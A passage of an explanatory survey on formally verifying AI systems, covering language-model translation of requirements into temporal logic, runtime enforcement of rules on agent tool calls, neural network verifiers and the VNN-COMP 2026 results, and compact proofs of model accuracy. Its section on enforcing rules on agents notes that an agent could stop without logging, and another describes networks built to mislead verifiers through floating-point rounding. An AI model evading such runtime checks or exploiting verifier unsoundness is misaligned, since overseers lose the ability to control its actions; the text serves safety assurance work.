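Language models can write temporal formulas from ordinary prose, but their scores depend heavily on the test. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found near-perfect results on older benchmarks. On their own benchmark, translation systems handled temporal structure well but struggled with *grounding*, which means matching phrases such as "delete a file" to the statements defined for a particular system, and the misnamed `cancel` event was an error of this kind.

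*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports the same weakness on a harder benchmark. GPT-4o, given five examples, produced a formula equivalent to the correct one 14.7 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 15.4 per cent of the time. Both often used names that did not exist in the system. The paper's own method reached 27.8 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so their scores are little evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 perform. The pattern of difficulty may last longer than these scores. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that success falls as the formula gets larger and its temporal operators are nested more deeply, while the length of the English sentence has a less consistent effect.

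A stronger model cannot settle what an ambiguous sentence means. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) covers 218 real requirements for systems such as ventilators, aircraft and robots. Experts accepted as many as 64 different formulas as plausible readings of a single requirement. The paper's tool, ARTEMIS, uses a language model to translate each requirement into a restricted form of English in which every sentence has one exact meaning. A program then converts the result into LTL. Even with up to 1,000 attempts per requirement, ARTEMIS found no plausible formula for 14 per cent of them.

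To choose among the candidates, ARTEMIS asks the user to judge *distinguishing traces*, which some candidates accept and others reject. For example, the trace `a d d` would separate `¬d W a` from the fresh-approval rule. Each answer eliminates about half the candidates where possible, so simulated users never needed to judge more than 11 traces per requirement, compared with up to 93 for an earlier method. The simulated users always answered according to an expert's formula, but real people would make mistakes.

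In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested a similar tool, PICK, on people. Novices who judged traces arrived at the correct LTL formula in 56 per cent of 150 attempts. In the surveys by Greenman and colleagues, people trained in LTL had written correct formulas for the same problems 43 and 44 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the novices, because the correct formula was always among their candidates, whereas the trained people had to write their own.

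The test on access-control policies was fairer because it had a control group. On a policy about who may edit financial documents, 40 per cent of people who picked from a list were right, compared with 66 to 70 per cent of those who judged example requests. The gains on the other two policies were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses panels of language models to judge traces, which saves human effort. Prasad and colleagues object to using AI to check AI in this way, because the model that writes a formula and the model that judges it may share a misconception. A panel also cannot determine which of several reasonable readings the company intended.

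### Enforcing a specification on a language-model agent

Developers can enforce temporal rules on a language-model agent while it runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) does this for tool calls, the commands through which a model acts on other software. The model proposes a call, and the system passes it on only if the trace would still satisfy the specification with the call added. Otherwise the system asks the model for another call, and after a set number of failures it returns an error. The paper proves that if a trace satisfied the specification before a tool call, it still does afterwards.

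This works well for the fresh-approval rule but less well for the logging rule. With strong next, the system would reject every deletion, because the log entry does not exist yet. With weak next, it would allow the deletion and then reject every call except the log entry. The agent could still stop without logging anything, because a check that only blocks calls cannot make it act.

The rule also depends on grounding. If the agent runs a script that deletes a file, the trace may contain only "run script", and the rule protects the file only if the system recognises that call as `d`. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) cites other approaches to enforcing rules, including AgentSpec, which lets users customise the rules it enforces, and ProbGuard, which tries to predict violations before they happen.

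### Whether formalizing intent is the main challenge

Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the key challenge for reliable AI-written software is turning what people want into specifications a computer can check. AI now writes code faster than people can review it, and the code usually looks right. A request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both, and a program that implements the wrong reading still runs without errors. Verification tools cannot catch this mistake without a specification of the intended behavior.

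Lahiri thinks the hardest part is checking the specification itself, because only the user knows what it should mean. GPT-4 once wrote a Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated test revealed the flaw. The test alters the outputs in correct input-output pairs and measures how many of the altered pairs the specification rejects.

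Asking the user a few well-chosen questions also helps. TiCoder, a tool from Lahiri's group, generates several candidate programs and asks the user about inputs for which their outputs differ. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent when they used TiCoder.

This evidence comes from small, self-contained functions. Lahiri acknowledges this limitation and lists side effects and concurrency among the open problems. An agent that deletes files has side effects at every step, so results on list functions may not carry over to it.

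People may also have no settled intention to formalize. Prasad and colleagues give the example of writing a pattern to match the countries of "North America", which has no single correct answer. Questions like TiCoder's partly address this problem by making the user decide. But one user's answers cannot represent everyone at risk, so Ammann's programme funds research on combining the preferences of many people.

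A safety guarantee also needs a world model, which may be as hard to get right as the specification. Lahiri's claim is therefore strongest for software whose environment is well understood, such as parsers for network messages. For these parsers, AI has already helped write specifications that compile into verified code. For agents acting in the world, formalizing intent is one of at least two main challenges.

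### Checks that catch a wrong formula

A careful writer starts by breaking the requirement down. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) judges translations with a checklist that human writers can also use. It covers the basic statements a requirement mentions, the temporal operators it needs and what each applies to, and any order between conditions and responses. A writer who applies it to the deletion rule has to ask whether "approval" covers one deletion or many.

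The writer then collects example traces and asks the people who want the rule to judge each one before they see any formula. The examples should include a session in which nothing happens, one that ends with a deletion and one with two approvals in a row. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, rather than whether a particular one is, to counter their tendency to accept what they are shown.

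Counterexamples are useful even before there is a system to verify. The writer can use a model checker to search for a trace that satisfies the formula but has two deletions and only one approval. For `¬d W a`, it would return a trace such as `a d d`. For the fresh-approval rule, it would show that none exists.

The writer next tests for vacuity by looking, for every implication, for a run of the real system in which the left side becomes true. If there is none, either the specification uses the wrong name for the event or the event cannot happen. Breaking the system on purpose also helps, for example by switching off the permission check. If the verifier still reports success, the specification or the model does not capture what the check was for.

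*Mutation* tests whether the examples can catch errors in the formula. The writer makes small changes to the formula and checks that each altered version gives the wrong verdict on at least one example. Prasad and colleagues choose changes that match known misconceptions, such as a missing "always". In the fresh-approval rule, the trace `a d d` exposes a missing G, `a d` exposes strong next in place of weak next, and `– –` exposes U in place of the first W.

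Changing the second W to U still gives the right verdict on all six traces in the table, but the formula now requires another approval at some point after a deletion, unless the session ends immediately. To catch this error, the writer has to add a seventh trace, `a d –`, in which the agent deletes a file with approval and then does other work.

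## Running neural network verifiers

A rule such as "no forward move from cell 9" works only if the controller knows which cell the robot is in. If the robot uses a camera to find its position, a trained network estimates the cell from the image, and nobody can check millions of weights by reading them. A neural network verifier can prove some properties of such a network if the network is small enough and the property is narrow enough.

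### What a verifier takes and returns

Two well-known verifiers are α,β-CROWN and Marabou. α,β-CROWN won the field's annual competition in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For either tool, the user normally supplies the network in ONNX, a standard file format for moving networks between programs, and writes the input region and output property in a second file, using a small language called VNN-LIB. The user usually also sets a time limit.

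The following network is small enough to verify by hand:

```
y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2)
```

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Suppose both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the claim is that y is at most 2.5. In VNN-LIB the user describes a counterexample, which here is an input in the region whose output is too large:

```
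(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 2.5))
```

The answer `unsat` means that no counterexample exists, so the claim is proved. The answer `sat` comes with a counterexample, which the user can confirm by running the network on it. If the verifier runs out of time, the claim may be true or false.

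### Intervals, lines and cases

The method that needs the least computation is *interval bound propagation*, which tracks the smallest and largest value each quantity can take. Here x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives at most 2 and y is at most 4. This bound is too weak to prove the claim. It is loose because the method bounds each ReLU separately, even though both depend on the same inputs and no input makes both equal 2.

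*Linear relaxation* keeps some of that dependence. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. Replacing each ReLU with this line gives

```
y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 - x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3
```

The two x2 terms cancel, which improves the bound from 4 to 3. CROWN, which α,β-CROWN extends, makes such substitutions layer by layer from the output back to the inputs.

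To get below 2.5, the verifier has to *branch*. A ReLU is *unstable* if its input can be either positive or negative, and only unstable ReLUs need the approximate line. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU and treats the two signs of its input as separate cases. That ReLU is exactly linear in each case.

| Case | Bound on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 2 | Proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 3 | Split again |
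| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 | Proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | Proved |

The claim is therefore true. y has a maximum of exactly 2, which it reaches whenever x1 = 1. This combination of splitting and bounding is called *branch and bound*. With enough time, it can prove or disprove any such claim about a ReLU network, but 30 unstable ReLUs can produce over a billion cases. The problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

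### What alpha and beta optimize

The line above a ReLU is fixed by the range of its input, but the verifier can choose the line below it. ReLU(z) is at least αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. Using the same α for both ReLUs in the example shows that y is at least 2α·x1, and so at least −2α. A slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −2, while a slope of 0 gives 0, the true minimum. In a large network the best slope differs between ReLUs, so α,β-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so if the search stops early, the bound may be looser but is still valid.

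The β parameters make use of the case splits. Suppose that, in the case x1 + x2 ≤ 0, another output of the network equals 2·x1 + x2. Over the whole square its maximum is 3, at the corner (1, 1), but that corner does not belong to this case. Within the case, −β(x1 + x2) is never negative for β ≥ 0, so adding it to the formula still gives an upper bound:

```
2·x1 + x2 - β(x1 + x2) = (2 - β)·x1 + (1 - β)·x2
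```

With β = 1 this is just x1, so the bound falls from 3 to 1, which is exact. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced these parameters because earlier bound propagation could not take the splits into account. Other verifiers handled the splits with linear programming, which is slow and hard to run on GPUs. Beta-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming.

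### How Marabou searches

Marabou treats the same query as a set of constraints and looks for values that satisfy them all. The sums in the network become linear equations, the input region becomes bounds, and the negated claim becomes y ≥ 2.5. Each ReLU is a separate constraint linking its input to its output.

Marabou first relaxes the ReLU constraints and solves the linear part. It might choose x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which makes both ReLU inputs 1. The relaxation allows each output to be as high as 1.5, so the solver can set both to 1.25 and reach y = 2.5. The true outputs are both 1, so each ReLU constraint is violated by 0.25. Marabou's default procedure tries to reduce the total violation, here 0.5, to zero. If it succeeds, it has found a counterexample. Otherwise it splits on the ReLU that affects the total most and tries again in each case.

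The two tools have converged somewhat. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou now runs a CROWN-style analysis by default whenever it reaches a new case. Marabou's main strength is flexibility, because users can add constraints directly in Python. Researchers used this to study a network that schedules computing jobs. For most of the job profiles they examined, they proved that users could not get a job done earlier by misstating its needs, but they also found cases where users could. Marabou also found infinite loops in a robot navigation system. It came second in the 2023 competition, ahead of every other tool that ran only on CPUs, but did not compete in 2025 or 2026.

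### The practical skills

The first step is to export the network, which can silently change what the verifier checks. Some exporters record only the operations from one sample run, so they miss any branch that run did not take. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists other common errors, such as a different padding convention, a wrong attention mask or a network left in training mode. A sensible precaution is to run the same inputs through the original network and the exported file and compare the outputs.

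Encoding the property requires care because the file describes failure. For a classifier with ten labels, failure means that any of the nine wrong labels outscores the correct one, and a user who forgets one label proves a weaker claim. Some properties can't be written in the language. One power-grid benchmark in the 2026 competition needed sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB could not express, so the benchmark's designers built the calculation into the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the language a precise syntax, type system and meaning, which the first version lacked. The new version can also express nonlinear conditions and claims about several networks at once.

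The user then chooses how to compute bounds and how to split the problem. Splitting the input region works well when there are few inputs, and Marabou's parallel mode does this by default for up to ten inputs. For images, which have thousands of inputs, splitting ReLUs is usually better. One popular rule estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the best. Another computes actual bounds for the few most promising candidates, which takes more computation per split but may need fewer splits.

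A GPU can bound many cases at once, but each case needs memory for the bounds of every layer, so larger networks require smaller batches. The GPUs available in the 2026 competition had at most 24 gigabytes of memory.

After a timeout, the best bound is still valid and worth reading. If it has fallen steadily from 3 to 2.6 and the claim needs 2.5, more time will probably help. If it stays at 3, a different splitting rule may help, though in the example above the bound was also 3 after the first split and the second split finished the proof. Searching for counterexamples first can save hours of trying to prove a false claim. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, runs one counterexample search and then CROWN without branching. It solved 46 per cent of the main track, so a beginner can get useful results before learning to tune a complex verifier.

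Sometimes the best option is to train a different network. *Certified training* penalises a network for loose worst-case bounds as well as for wrong answers, which makes it easier to verify. A 2026 benchmark by Konstantin Kaulen uses networks trained this way to classify small photographs, with every pixel allowed to change by up to 2/255 of its range:

| Network | Accuracy | Proved correct and robust | Timed out after 1,000 seconds |
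|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network is more accurate, but the verifier proved it robust on fewer images. It is not necessarily less robust, because if every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, it would score 74.6 per cent and the narrower network 72.6 per cent. Comparing the networks by their number of proofs therefore measures the verifier as well as the networks.

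### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 ran 13 tools on 3,618 *instances*, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters and the largest had 138 million. α,β-CROWN solved 94 per cent of the 3,373 instances in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. Almost a third of those 3,373 instances came from one benchmark with a tiny network, and α,β-CROWN solved 91 per cent of the rest. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

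| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
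| VGG-16 photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. α,β-CROWN solved every instance for the largest network, but some of those instances allow changes to only a single pixel. It left 77 instances unsolved for the vision transformers, which are far smaller. Their designers had removed the cases that simple methods could solve, so solve rates on different benchmarks are not directly comparable. They had also cut the number of layers to two or three and replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify. Language models have billions of parameters and many more layers, so these results provide little evidence about verifying a whole language model.

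Vibecheck, the tool in second place, solved 92 per cent of the main track without an incorrect result. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. AI can evidently write a competitive verifier, so knowing how to pose the right query becomes more valuable relative to knowing how to build the tool.

### What local robustness leaves unproved

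Many of these benchmarks test *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. For the corridor robot, a typical result would be that one photograph taken in cell 9 still produces the answer "cell 9" even if every pixel changes slightly.

This proves nothing about the next photograph. It also does not cover a dirty lens or a person standing in the way, because these change some pixels a lot. One competition benchmark tests camera movements, but with example ranges as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. A network can also be robustly wrong, answering "cell 7" for every slight variation of a photograph from cell 9. Proving how often a network is right across all its inputs requires other methods, such as compact proofs.

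For text, even defining a small change is hard. The sentence benchmark uses a separate language model to turn each sentence and its paraphrases into lists of numbers, then draws the smallest box around them. The verifier checks every point in the box. A new paraphrase might fall outside the box, and a point inside it might match no sentence, so the 662 counterexamples do not show that 662 sentences have a paraphrase that fools the classifier. The verification also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

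An agent also acts repeatedly, and each action changes what it sees next. Even if each decision is locally robust, a series of them can still lead the agent into the laboratory.

Attaching a second network that generates images lets a verifier cover more of them. A competition benchmark does this for a car's camera. The generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. The verifier checks that the network under test recovers roughly the right distance for whole ranges of these five inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 instances. A proof covers every image the generator can produce from inputs in those ranges, but the real camera may produce others.

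### Learned certificates for controllers

Verifiers can prove more about an agent's behaviour over time when given a certificate. For stability, the certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. V can be a trained neural network, and the verifier then checks that it decreases.

Suppose a robot is x metres from the middle of the corridor and its controller halves that distance at each step. Let V be |x|, which a small network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The user joins the controller, the model of the robot's motion and two copies of V into one network, whose output is

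```
V(next x) - V(x)
```

The verifier must prove that this output is negative. The output is zero at x = 0, so the user leaves out a small region around the target and checks, say, x from 0.1 to 1. Intervals alone fail because they bound V(next x) and V(x) separately, at most 0.5 and at least 0.1, which allows an increase of 0.4. They succeed after the user splits the region into four ranges, 0.1–0.19, 0.19–0.36, 0.36–0.7 and 0.7–1, because half of each range's upper end is less than its lower end. A linear bound needs no split, since the output is −0.5x. Negative values of x work the same way.

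The quadrotor benchmark has the same structure in six dimensions. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and no other tool solved more than nine. α,β-CROWN's developers report in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that an improvement to the tool had already cut the time for proofs about Lyapunov functions by more than half. The quadrotor benchmark's world model is a small network that approximates the aircraft's motion, so applying the proof to the real aircraft requires a bound on the approximation error.

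In another benchmark, cersyve, tools check safety certificates over the entire range of possible states. They must determine whether every state the certificate accepts is safe and whether every step from an accepted state leads to another accepted state. The second condition is the invariant from the corridor proof, but here a network has learned it. The best tools proved six of the 12 certificates and found counterexamples to the other six. Developers can add such counterexamples to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the check.

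When chance affects the outcome, the certificate can be a *supermartingale*, a non-negative quantity whose expected value never increases. If V is at least 1 in every harmful state and equals p at the start, the probability of ever reaching harm is at most p. The slipping robot has a simple one. Let k be the number of risky forward commands left in the shift, and let V be k/10,000 outside the laboratory and 1 inside it. A risky command slips with probability 1 in 10,000, so the expected value of V afterwards is

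```
1/10,000 × 1 + 9,999/10,000 × (k - 1)/10,000 ≤ k/10,000
```

At the start k is 100, which again gives the 1 per cent bound. For a learned V, the user asks the verifier to prove that the average of V over the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, never exceeds its current value. If the disturbance is continuous, such as wind, the user can divide it into a finite number of ranges and take the highest value of V in each.

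### When a verifier wrongly reports a proof

Computers round numbers, whereas most verifiers reason about exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. An attacker can put such a sum into a network and multiply the result by a large weight, so that the network behaves differently depending on the order in which the hardware adds the terms.

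*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate verifiers' guarantees. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the arithmetic where they run, and these networks misled every verifier tested. This is a strong argument against accepting a proof about a network from an untrusted supplier without knowing how the network will run. Honest training is unlikely to produce such a network, but a verification result with a very small margin could still change on different hardware.

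Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The worst tool gave 955 such answers, largely because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with standard searches.

The competition catches false counterexamples more reliably than false proofs. The organisers run the network on every reported counterexample, but they usually reject a reported proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other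 benchmarks, so its result here could reflect either a real advance or a bug.

### Marabou's proof certificates

A certificate can settle such doubts. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, made Marabou record a proof tree whose branches are the case splits. Each leaf holds a list of multipliers that turn the linear equations into a contradiction. In the example above, when both ReLUs are active, the equations are

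```
y  = f1 + f2
f1 = b1
f2 = b2
b1 = x1 + x2
b2 = x1 - x2
```

Here b1 and b2 are the inputs to the ReLUs, and f1 and f2 are their outputs. With every multiplier equal to 1, the sum of the equations simplifies to y = 2·x1. Since 2·x1 is at most 2, this contradicts y ≥ 2.5. The checker only has to do this arithmetic for each leaf and confirm that the splits cover every case. Farkas' lemma, a result from linear programming, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a leaf's linear constraints have no solution.

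On the aircraft benchmark, recording proofs added an average of 5.7 per cent to the running time, and checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it. The overhead can be far higher on hard problems. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proof size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. As of 2024, recording proofs did not work with some of Marabou's features, including parallel search.

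The checker must be correct too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker for Marabou's proof trees. The checker is written in Imandra, a system that can both run programs and prove theorems about them. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for every `unsat` answer as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, because users could trust the results without reviewing the AI-written code.

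### Links to proof assistants

Even a certified result about a network is only one step in a proof about the robot that uses it. Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of systems that contain networks, connects verifiers to proof assistants. Talk slides on Vehicle, published by the Topos Institute (2025), divide the work into three proofs.

For the corridor robot, the *environment proof* would show that the robot stays out of the laboratory if its position estimate is never wrong by more than one cell and the controller blocks forward moves whenever the estimate is 8 or more. The proof works on a dry floor because a robot in cell 9 always has an estimate of at least 8. A person or an AI prover can write it in a proof assistant without knowing the network's weights.

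The *network proof* establishes a property of the network's numerical inputs and outputs. According to the slides, this is infeasible in a proof assistant because networks are massive and have no parts with a clear meaning, so a verifier does it. The *embedding proof* shows that the numerical property implies the claim about cells. It must account for how the software scales the image and converts the network's output into a cell number, and a mistake here would make the other two proofs irrelevant. The slides don't settle which tool should do this step.

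TorchLean removes some of these gaps by defining the network in Lean. Training, running and verifying the network all refer to this definition. An outside tool such as α,β-CROWN can supply bounds, and Lean checks them against the definition before accepting the result. The proofs do not cover GPU code, so its agreement with the definition is an explicit assumption.

This approach is still much weaker than a specialised verifier. On 30 questions about a network that reads handwritten digits, TorchLean's own linear bounds proved six, while an external program using optimized slopes found bounds that would prove 13. These checks used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel cannot reason about, so the arithmetic had to be trusted. TorchLean also has a precise model of 32-bit arithmetic, but it is slow. One stage of refining a learned controller took about 0.015 seconds in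 Python and about 20 minutes with that model.

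## Proving how well a trained network performs

A compact proof puts a lower bound on how often the robot's camera network is right, which local robustness does not show. No computer could run the network on every possible photograph to measure this directly, but the proof needs far less computation because it uses knowledge of how the network works.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tries the method on very small transformers. The method starts with *mechanistic interpretability*, working out what algorithm a network's weights implement. The prover then uses linear algebra to turn that account into a calculation in which every approximation must err on the low side.

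### A program and an argument

The theorem concerns a network's *expected score*, its average score over a stated distribution of inputs. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, this is the network's accuracy. The proof has two parts. One is a program C that reads the network's weights and computes a number. The other is an argument Q that this number never exceeds the expected score, whatever the weights are:

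```
for every network M:  C(M) ≤ expected score of M
```

Running C on the trained network gives a number b, and Q guarantees that the network scores at least b. The complete proof is Q plus a record of C's run. The record is much longer than Q, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations C performs.

Some versions of C can be written without knowing how the network works. A program that always returns 0 satisfies the condition, and so does one that runs the network on every input and reports the exact accuracy. C could also run the network on half the inputs and count the rest as wrong, which takes half the computation and gives a bound of 50 per cent for a perfect network. A compact proof has to give a better bound than these programs do for the same amount of computation.

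Because Q covers all possible weights, a mistaken idea about the network leads to a low bound but cannot produce a false guarantee. For instance, C may treat the order of the inputs as unimportant, but it must then calculate how much the order could matter in this particular network and lower its result to match.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

The main experiment used a task called Max-of-4, in which the network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to run them all and compare the results with what was proved. Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers from different random starting points. Each had a single *attention head*, the component that decides how much each input contributes to the output, and lacked the layers of ReLU-like units that transformers usually have.

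All the networks learned roughly the same algorithm. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies the number it attends to most. A *direct path* carries the last number straight to the output and has little effect. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01 per cent of inputs.

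The researchers wrote 102 versions of C and ran them on every network. The table gives average results for four of the versions. The cubic proof is called that because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible input values.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | What C exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | Nothing |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | One number decides the answer, and order hardly matters |
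| Subcubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | Larger numbers get more attention, whatever the last number is |
| Quadratic attention and direct path | 28.3% | 2²¹ | The attention scores follow almost a single pattern |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less work than brute force. Consider the input 5, 17, 40, 22. The network produces its answer at the position of the last number. Each of the four numbers raises or lowers the score of any wrong answer, say 41, relative to the score of 40. If we ignore positions, the size of each number's effect depends only on that number and the last one. Suppose 40 scores higher than 41 when the first two numbers are both 5, and also when they are both 17. Then 40 also scores higher when one is 5 and the other is 17, because the total effect lies between the totals in those two cases.

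C therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ (262,144) such combinations, however long the input is. C assumes the worst case for positions and multiplies the network's matrices together once at the start instead of for every input. Gross told Filan that this step requires knowing only that the network gets its answer by attending to one number.

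To run in less than cubic time, C cannot go through every combination of three numbers. Instead, it groups the numbers that are at least a certain gap below the largest and assumes the worst case for the group. If any other number is closer to the largest than that, C counts the answer as wrong, which is one reason the guarantee is so much weaker.

C also has to bound sums without examining every combination of their terms. In the made-up example below, two parts of a network contribute to the right answer's lead. Both depend on whether the largest number is A or B, and each also varies slightly with some other number.

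| | Largest is A | Largest is B |
|---|---|---|
| First part | 10 or 11 | −10 or −9 |
| Second part | −9 or −8 | 11 or 12 |

The lead is never below 1. Taking the minimum of each part separately gives −10 − 9 = −19. This bound is useless because it treats the largest number as both A and B. A better method first adds the second part's average, −8.5 for A and 11.5 for B, to the first part. The minimum is then 1.5 in both columns. The second part falls at most 0.5 below its average, so the lead is at least 1. This "mean+diff" trick raised the subcubic guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

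The proofs save more computation over brute force as the input gets longer. For a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

### Why small errors add up to an empty bound

When Gross and colleagues deleted the part of the attention that depends on position, average accuracy rose from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent. An experimenter would conclude from this that the part does nothing, but a proof has to rule out every way it could do harm. Gross compares this to having to show, when explaining how a person grows, that no molecule in the body acts as a poison.

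The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. One pattern in the result is about 620 times as strong as the next, so C can use that pattern and bound the small remainder. But multiplying the matrices takes most of the time. C can avoid this by simplifying each matrix separately and bounding the combined effect of the four remainders. That bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

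Suppose, for example, that every entry in the leftovers is 0.1 or −0.1 at random, and each of the three multiplications sums over 32 terms. An entry of the final product is then a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms, each 0.0001 or −0.0001. Most of them cancel, and a typical total is about 0.018. If C doesn't use the signs, it has to allow for every term having the same sign, which gives 3.3, about 180 times as much. More layers would widen the gap.

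Filan asked why one wouldn't simply multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this is feasible even in large networks when nothing comes between the matrices, but real networks have nonlinear steps such as ReLU there. Considering every way these steps might interact can take as much computation as running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

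As a remedy, Gross suggests changing the network. Further training might suppress the noise that serves no function. But some of the noise comes from parts that do useful work on other inputs, and developers would have to rearrange these parts so that they avoid interfering with each other by design instead of by luck.

### How much a proof assistant checked

The Max-of-4 work required neither Lean nor Rocq. Gross told Filan in 2025 that he and his colleagues write C in PyTorch and prove Q with pen and paper, though a proof assistant could handle both. The paper only sketches some of its arguments for the subcubic proofs. Q is about exact real numbers, but C runs in floating-point arithmetic, and the paper leaves the difference to future work. The trusted base therefore includes PyTorch, a long handwritten argument and an assumption about rounding.

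Someone who wanted a machine-checked version would have to define the network and C in Lean, prove Q and bound the rounding errors. The subcubic proof's roughly two million operations are few for a computer, but Lean's precise model of 32-bit arithmetic is slow, as the TorchLean experiments showed. Because the single word `rfl` can set off an enormous computation in Lean, Gross and colleagues would measure a proof's length in such a system by the number of steps needed to check it, not by the length of its text.

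### Rearrangements and clock arithmetic

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a task from algebra. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. The networks are given two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect.

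Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. Wu and colleagues found that both had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. Their fuller explanation includes a symmetry. In an idealised network with exactly that symmetry, the right answer has the same lead for every pair of inputs, so C can find the lead by running that network once. C then bounds how far the real network departs from the ideal. If the lead is 5 and the departures can reduce it by at most 3, the real network still gives the right answer.

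The researchers trained 100 networks. Brute force took 2.2 seconds per network, and the new proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof gave a lower bound on accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 networks and 0 for about half. The researchers examined the failures and found that many of these networks did not work the way the explanation described. Across the 55 networks that fitted the explanation, the average bound was 91.7 per cent.

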